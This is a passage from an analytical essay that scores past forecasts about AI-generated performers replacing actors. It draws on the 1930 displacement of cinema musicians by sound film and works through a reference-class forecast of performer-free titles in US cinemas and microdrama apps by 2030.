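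The survey still has some value because managers know their own hiring plans better than outsiders do. However, they may have repeated what they read in the news, and the sponsors had an interest in a large number. The jobs that managers thought most exposed were mostly behind the camera, such as sound editing and 3D modelling. Journalists quoted the 204,000 figure in articles about actors, but the study hardly measured the risk to actors' jobs.

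### The sceptics' forecasts

At a CNBC investors' event in November 2024, Ben Affleck gave the best-known sceptical forecast, saying that films would be among the last things AI replaced. He thought AI could not replicate several actors working together in a room, or the taste needed to judge their work, and would not be able to for "a meaningful period of time". But he expected AI to cut the cost of film-making and said he would not like to be in the visual effects business.

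Under the rules applied to Russo, Affleck's forecast cannot miss a deadline because it has no date. Its claim about the order in which AI will replace different kinds of work is testable in principle. That claim has held up for cinema films, since *Sanxingdui* flopped and American studios still cast people. It has done badly for filmed drama in general, because Chinese producers dropped actors from most new microdramas about sixteen months after Affleck spoke, long before AI had taken over many office jobs. Affleck was talking about films, so counting microdramas as a direct miss would be unfair, but anyone who took his remark as reassurance for working actors in general was misled.

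Verdict's *What does AI mean for the future of film?* (2023) concluded that AI was best seen "only as a supporting mechanism" in the industry. Three years later, that describes the large studios reasonably well but does not describe the microdrama studios at all.

In a sceptical forecast, Deloitte predicted that in 2025 the biggest film and television studios, especially in the United States and the European Union, would spend less than 3% of their production budgets on generative AI tools for making content. There seems to be no published total to check this against, but it is probably true. Low spending on AI would not necessarily mean that few jobs were lost, because the tools are cheap. Suppose a studio with a $100 million budget uses $2 million of AI tools to replace $20 million of filming and wages. Its budget falls to $82 million, and AI makes up 2.4% of it, which is still below Deloitte's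 3%.

### Forecasting platforms

In February 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 40% chance that within five years AI could make a short cartoon clip roughly matching a request, and a 2% chance that it could make a film to order that was as good as a big-budget one. OpenAI demonstrated such clips within about a year, with its video model Sora. The 40% forecast has a Brier score of $(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

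Alexander's second forecast became a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, about whether an AI will be able to generate a full, high-quality film from a prompt in 2028. Traders have mostly put the chance well above 2%. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, but the AI does not have to be available to the public, so the answer could be yes even if no Hollywood actor has lost work.

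General forecasting tournaments rarely cover performers, but their results help show which way forecasters tend to err. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, published an analysis of AI forecasts from a prize tournament on the platform Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

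Todd's review covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever the leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to eighteen months. Todd also underestimated progress, predicting a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

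Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's figures the total had already reached $100 billion in July.

Russo and Katzenberg do not fit the pattern of forecasters who expected too little. They predicted finished films and the labour needed to make them, not benchmark scores. Film production depends on much more than a model's ability.

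### Why capability and replacement forecasts miss in opposite directions

Respondents to the 2023 survey had to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, regardless of whether any laboratory would want to. A capability forecast can come true years before the average producer replaces performers, because replacement requires thousands of producers to decide separately that a generated performer is cheaper, good enough, legal and acceptable to their audience.

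The surveys also tell respondents to ignore any advantage a worker has simply from being human, with jury service as the example. This makes little difference for a surgeon or a truck driver, but a singer's fans may care a great deal that the singer is a person. The instruction therefore excludes one of the main reasons a capable machine might not replace a performer.

Respondents seem to think differently when a question mentions jobs. In 2023 they put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave 2116 as the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have read the occupation question as asking about actual adoption. The form of the question also mattered. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when people named a year for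 a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year.

The date of replacement is the date the technology becomes capable plus the time producers and audiences take to adopt it. A hypothetical forecaster in 2016 might have expected generated songs to reach hit quality in 2027 and take a tenth of all listening two years later, in 2029. If they reached hit quality in 2024 but did not take a tenth of listening until 2034, the forecast would be three years too late on capability and five years too early on replacement, because adoption took ten years instead of two.

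The delay between AI being able to do something and an industry adopting it can also be much shorter than expected, as it was with microdramas. Someone who thought in 2024 that AI would be able to generate a watchable serial in 2028, and that producers would then take five years to switch, would have predicted a switch in 2033. It happened in 2026, because both estimates were too slow and the errors added up. In other cases, one estimate is too fast and the other too slow, so the errors cancel out and the forecaster gets the date right despite being wrong about both the technology and the industry.

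## Which errors recur and how to correct a current forecast

Most predictions about synthetic performers gave no date, so a scorecard can cover only some of them. Two more dated predictions come from the years before *The Spirits Within* opened. *Moths to the Flame*, a 1990s book about computers, predicted that fake video would be indistinguishable from the real thing "by decade's end". In 2000, TIME's *Cinema*, a report from the film's Honolulu studio, predicted that screens would be full of synthetic actors in "a couple more decades".

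### The scorecard

The table lists 24 forecasts that gave a due date or made an absolute claim. For Joe Russo's forecast, it uses the wording reported in The A.V. Club, which describes an *Avengers* film so convincing that viewers would not know AI had made it. That wording rules out a more generous reading of his forecast.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Sense of replacement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
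| Steve Glenn | Early 1990s | Believable virtual actors, so commercials need fewer actors | Appearance, paid work | Early 2000s | False |
| *Moths to the Flame* | 1990s | Fake video indistinguishable from real | Appearance | 2000 | False |
| Mike Boudry | 1997 | Virtual actors | Appearance | 2002 | Arguably true of invented characters, false of revived stars |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Virtual artists taken seriously in all the arts | Performance | 2019 | False |
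| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Many leading artists are machines | Performance | 2029 | Open |
| Peter Riva | 1999 | Marlene Dietrich "fully brought back to life" | Appearance | 2009 | False |
| TIME | 2000 | Screens full of synthetic actors | Appearance | About 2020 | False |
| Kenn Raaf | 2000 | Ten virtual-newsreader sites with 100,000 viewers each | Audience | About 2002 | False |
| ShinCine | 2001 | Film starring a digital Bruce Lee | Appearance | 2004 | False |
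| Smith | 2002 | Actor-driven digital lead in a live-action film | Appearance | 2022 | True on a loose reading, false on a strict one |
| Smith | 2002 | An actor will always drive the figure | Performance | None ("always") | False by 2026 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Speech as good as a voice actor's | Performance | 2025 | Probably true |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Song indistinguishable from a given artist's | Performance | Early 2027 | Probably true |
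| AI researchers | 2016 | Song good enough for the US Top 40 | Performance | Late 2027 | Open |
| Magic City Films | 2019 | James Dean in *Finding Jack* | Appearance | November 2020 | False |
| Travis Cloyd | 2021 | James Dean in *Back to Eden* | Appearance | 2022 | False |
| Gartner | 2022 | Blockbuster with 90% AI content | Unclear | 2030 | Open |
| WGSN | By 2023 | Virtual influencer market of $22 billion | Revenue | 2025 | False |
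| Scott Alexander | 2023 | 40% chance of cartoon clips on request | Performance | 2028 | Happened within about a year |
| Joe Russo | 2023 | Convincing film made by AI | Performance | April 2025 | False |
| Jeffrey Katzenberg | 2023 | World-class animation with a tenth of the labour | Paid work | November 2026 | False |
| Deloitte | 2024 | Big studios spend under 3% of budgets on generative AI | Paid work, indirectly | 2025 | Probably true |
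| Maoyan | 2026 | *Sanxingdui* takes under 150,000 yuan | Audience | End of its run | False, it took far more |
| SAG-AFTRA | 2026 | Only a handful of Synthetics | Paid work | June 2030 | Open |

Four of the 24 forecasts are still open. Of the other 20, 14 were false, two depend on how they are read, and four predicted events that happened or probably happened. Those four either concerned only what a machine could do or predicted that studios would spend little. Twelve of the 14 false forecasts overestimated synthetic performers. The other two, Smith's "always" forecast and Maoyan's ticket sales forecast, underestimated them. The 70% failure rate is probably too high for forecasts in general, because writers repeat failed forecasts more often than successful ones.

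### Recurring errors

One forecast can show several errors, and some of these assignments are debatable.

| Error | Number | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by stars, leads or hits | 10 | Kurzweil (2029), Riva, ShinCine, Smith (2022), AI researchers (Top 40), Magic City, Cloyd, Gartner, Russo, Katzenberg |
| Treating a realistic image as a finished performance | 6 | Glenn, *Moths to the Flame*, Boudry, Riva, TIME, Russo |
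| Overlooking the people behind the figure | 5 | Glenn, Boudry, Riva, TIME, Russo |
| Ignoring cost, or expecting it to fall too soon | 4 | Glenn, *Moths to the Flame*, TIME, Katzenberg |
| Assuming audiences will attach to a novelty | 3 | TIME, Raaf, WGSN |
| Assuming audiences will stay away from artificial figures | 1 | Maoyan |
| Ignoring contracts and rights | 2 | Glenn, Russo |
| Treating past failure as permanent | 1 | Smith ("always") |

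Only Glenn's forecast mentions everyday acting work, and none of the 24 is about extras, demo singers or catalogue models. Andy Jones, the animation director of *The Spirits Within*, told TIME that the idea was "to make Mel Gibson for less than $25 million a movie". Producers have found it much easier to do without people whose names sell no tickets than to save fees of that size. A forecast about jobs should therefore start with work that producers buy in bulk from performers viewers don't know.

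TIME's reporter noticed "a little too much artful puppetry" in the characters' faces and unnaturally harsh light on their skin, and called these nitpicks, but they were the hard part. Dennis Muren, who worked on the effects for *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2*, said in TechRadar's *When will CGI humans actually fool us?* that the difficulty was "not only the look but the performance". Generative models have made both easier, but a convincing ten-second clip is still much easier to make than a film that people will sit through. Five of the six forecasters who made this mistake also overlooked the people behind the figure, who in Russo's case are the writers and editors.

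Sceptics as well as enthusiasts have misjudged cost. In 2001 Greg Krizman, a spokesman for the actors' union, told Backstage that a producer could hire "an awful lot of our members" for less than digital characters cost. He added that a large fall in the price might be more worrying. This was one of the better forecasts of the period because he named the condition under which it would stop holding. An employee of the effects company The Mill made the same point without the condition, asking in *Let me be your fantasy* (Mathieson, 2001) why anyone would build digital humans when there are thousands outside the window.

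Russo's forecast of made-to-order films with Marilyn Monroe omitted who would license her likeness. Katzenberg has since addressed rights in a September 2026 essay, which urges artists to negotiate consent, credit and pay but leaves questions about displaced jobs mostly unanswered, according to *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (Lang, 2026). Katzenberg also has a stake in those questions because he is launching an AI animation studio (Waxman, 2026, *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*).

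The sceptics' main error appears only once in the table because sceptics rarely commit to a date. Smith told UPI (2002) that acting was safe because "nobody knows how to get there", which was a good reason to expect a long wait but not an endless one. More recently, Landymore's *Three Years Ago Today, "Avengers" Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be* (April 2026) correctly scored Russo's forecast as a miss, then added that AI was "nowhere near good enough to generate entire movies". By then Chinese studios were releasing film-length generated serials by the tens of thousands. Most were poor, but Landymore's claim covered even poor films. Russo's missed deadline was only weak evidence about what AI could do a year later.

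### Cinema musicians and recorded sound

Machines replaced a large group of performers once before, in American cinemas around 1930. About 22,000 musicians worked in cinemas in 1926, accompanying silent films live, according to *Music History* (2010) in Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union. In International Musician's *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930), Joseph Weber, who led the American Federation of Musicians, said that film had multiplied theatre employment at least tenfold. Sound pictures then came "as a thunderbolt out of a clear sky". A forecaster in 1925 who relied on the trend would have predicted more work for musicians.

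The best job figures come from a union defence fund. Musicians with theatre work paid 2% of their income into it, so its records show how many still had jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) reported 19,780 payers in 1928–29, 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31, a fall of half in two years. Between January 1929 and January 1931, the number of cinemas with sound equipment rose from 1,300 to 13,128, about 60% of all American cinemas. The Depression probably explains some of the later losses, but not the early ones, because weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930.

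Other estimates were much less reliable. TIME's *Music* (1929) reported in May that sound films had put an estimated 35,000 musicians out of work, but by the union's count, fewer than that had ever played in cinemas. Later that year Weber put the number at 10,000, according to another of TIME's *Music* reports. A history by the American Federation of Musicians says about 22,000 lost their jobs, although nearly 10,000 still had theatre work in 1930–31.

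The losses fell on the least visible musicians. Small cinemas that showed only films had employed one to seven musicians each, and dismissed them. The grandest cinemas kept their orchestras of 50 to 75 because the concert was part of the programme, and theatres that mixed films with variety acts kept theirs too. On cost alone, large cinemas had more reason to dismiss their musicians, but people came partly to hear the orchestras. TIME put a 15-piece orchestra at $46,800 a year and sound equipment for a large cinema at $13,500 to $15,500, which the owner could recover in about four months. At the same wage, four musicians in a small cinema cost $12,480 a year and the equipment $9,000, which took nearly nine months to recover. Royalties and higher film rents lengthened both periods.

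That protection did not last. By 1936 the New York union was campaigning to bring live music and variety acts back to cinemas. It accused the RKO chain of taking over variety theatres and turning them into cinemas.

Contracts protected musicians for a while. Strikes in St Louis in 1927 won them seven weeks' full pay without having to play. In Akron, Ohio, one cinema's players had to sit in the pit for three hours on weekdays to perform for 15 minutes. Strikes in other cities in 1928 did not stop the dismissals. Weber concluded that strikes against the machines were futile and spent the union's money on persuading the public. The union's Music Defense League spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements that showed a robot tearing at a harp or grinding up instruments in a mincer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*.

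Weber predicted in 1931 that the public "will tire of mechanical music and will want the real thing". Weber (1932) wrote that the big cinema chains were offering about 60% more live entertainment than two years before. The New York union called off its strike against the cinemas in July 1937. Weber gave no date for the forecast, but it is hard to interpret it in a way that makes it true of cinemas.

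Sound also created jobs. Membership of the projectionists' and stagehands' union rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president credited the whole rise to projectionists. The big cinema chains claimed that the new jobs outnumbered the jobs musicians lost. But the union gained only about 7,700 members by its own figures, while about 10,000 musicians lost their jobs, and the new jobs did not go to the musicians.

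Musicians eventually won compensation but did not get their old jobs back. James Petrillo, who succeeded Weber in 1940, led strikes against the record companies. The strikes forced employers to set up royalty funds for displaced players (Brooks 1997, reviewing James Kraft's history *Stage to Studio*).

The precedent is a poor match for performer-free film in one respect, because human musicians still played the recorded scores. Only 150 to 175 of them worked in the Hollywood studios each week in 1929, at several times a theatre musician's wage. But the precedent is evidence against the common argument that audiences always return to live performers. Wade observes in *Will Human-Like Actors Replace Real Ones?* that recordings did not kill concerts and that music fans never sat in an auditorium to hear a player piano. Concerts did survive, but 90 million Americans a week went to the cinema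 in 1930, and more and more of them heard recorded orchestras there.

### Reference-class forecasting

The errors in the scorecard mostly come from reasoning about one technology or one star in isolation, which psychologists call the inside view. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* traces it to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes its steps from a 2003 article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past cases, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the present case within that distribution.

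Choosing the reference class is the hard part. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman gave the example of a film director, for whom the class could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He advised using several classes. If they give similar results, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

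*Meta question here*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains the sharper objection that a slight change to the reference class can reverse the forecast. One participant gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, which looks far more promising when grouped with technologies that preserve things or prolong patients' lives.

### A worked example

The question is whether titles with a human-looking, performer-free lead will take at least 10% of a given market's revenue in calendar year 2030. The example compares two markets, films in US cinemas and American microdrama apps. All the probabilities are illustrative.

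A forecaster might begin with nine markets in which producers have tried performer-free figures or could have: cinema films in the United States, cinema films in China, American television drama, recorded music, pop concerts, live streaming, online news bulletins, radio presenting and celebrity profiles on social media. As far as published data show, performer-free leads have not reached a tenth of any of these markets.

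That gives 0 successes in 9 cases, but a forecast of 0% would be absurd, since nine failures cannot prove that a tenth attempt will fail. Laplace's rule handles this. It assumes that before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every possible success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the average of $p$, weighted by how well each value fits the record, is

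$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For 0 of 9, the estimate is 1/11, or about 9%. Another 11 failures would lower it to 1/22, or about 4.5%. Each further failure lowers the estimate by less, and it never reaches zero, so Smith's "always" was too strong.

Chinese microdramas now count as a success in the class. AI-generated titles earned roughly a third of that market's revenue in 2026, and even if half of that went to cartoon-style titles, the rest would be more than a tenth of the market's revenue.

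| Reference class | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine markets | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| With Chinese microdramas | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| With cinema musicians as well | 2 | 11 | 23% |
| Chinese microdramas alone | 1 | 1 | 67% |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven, so Kahneman's advice applies, and the forecaster has to ask what made microdramas different and whether the market in question shares that feature. The calculation below starts from the 17% estimate, which is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Each condition multiplies the odds by more than 1 if it makes replacement more likely than in a typical market of the class, and by less than 1 if it makes replacement less likely.

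| Condition | US cinema films | American microdrama apps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | × 2 | × 4 |
| Contract coverage | × 0.5 | × 1.5 |
| Value of a known person | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| Control of distribution | × 0.5 | × 1.5 |
| Odds after adjustment | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Chance | 5% | 78% |

AI generation saves money on both cinema films and microdramas, but a cinema release also needs expensive marketing, which AI does not remove. The large studios will make most of their 2030 releases under the current SAG-AFTRA contract, which sets few terms for microdramas. Stars sell cinema tickets but matter little in a feed of short episodes. A microdrama app commissions its serials and decides what users see, so it can switch to generated serials on its own, whereas a studio would still have to persuade cinemas to book generated films.

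The method's weakness is that the conditions overlap. A market without stars usually has weak contracts too, so multiplying all four partly counts the same thing twice. The combined multiplier is 0.25 for cinema and 18 for the apps. A crude correction is to use its square root instead, which makes the chances about 9% for cinema and 46% for the apps.

### Does generative video break the reference class?

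One objection to counting these failures against a 2030 forecast is that most of them happened before anyone could generate an acted scene. Kyoko Date and Aki Ross needed performers and cost more than the people they were meant to replace. *The Outside View isn’t magic* argues more generally that the outside view adds nothing once you have a good enough model of how something works. Recorded sound also supports the objection, since musicians could not have foreseen it from the earlier history of theatre orchestras.

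There are two good replies to the argument that the technology has now broken with the past. First, people have announced such a break before. In 2001 *Discover* wrote that the "last bastion" of human discrimination, our ability to tell a real person on screen from a simulated one, was "about to crumble". Second, the reference class already includes cases from after the break. Generated songs can fool most listeners but still account for very little listening, and *Sanxingdui* flopped despite its modern video model. But these markets have had such tools for only a year or two, and the forecast period has another four to run, so the reference class probably understates the chance that the forecast will come true.

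A forecaster who thinks the old cases are worthless might start from 50%, or odds of 1. With the same multipliers, the chance is then 20% for cinema films and 95% for microdrama apps. A forecaster who is unsure whether the old cases are useful can average these figures with the original ones, which gives about 12% for cinema and 87% for the apps.

The chance for cinema remains far below that for the apps in every version, at 5% to 20% compared with 46% to 95%. The upper half of the range for the apps is more believable because Chinese producers switched within three months and recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly underestimated its speed. Cinema forecasts can also use the production schedule, since a studio film for release in 2030 would normally be in production by 2029. If no large studio has cast a performer-free lead by then, the chance for cinema should fall well below 5%.
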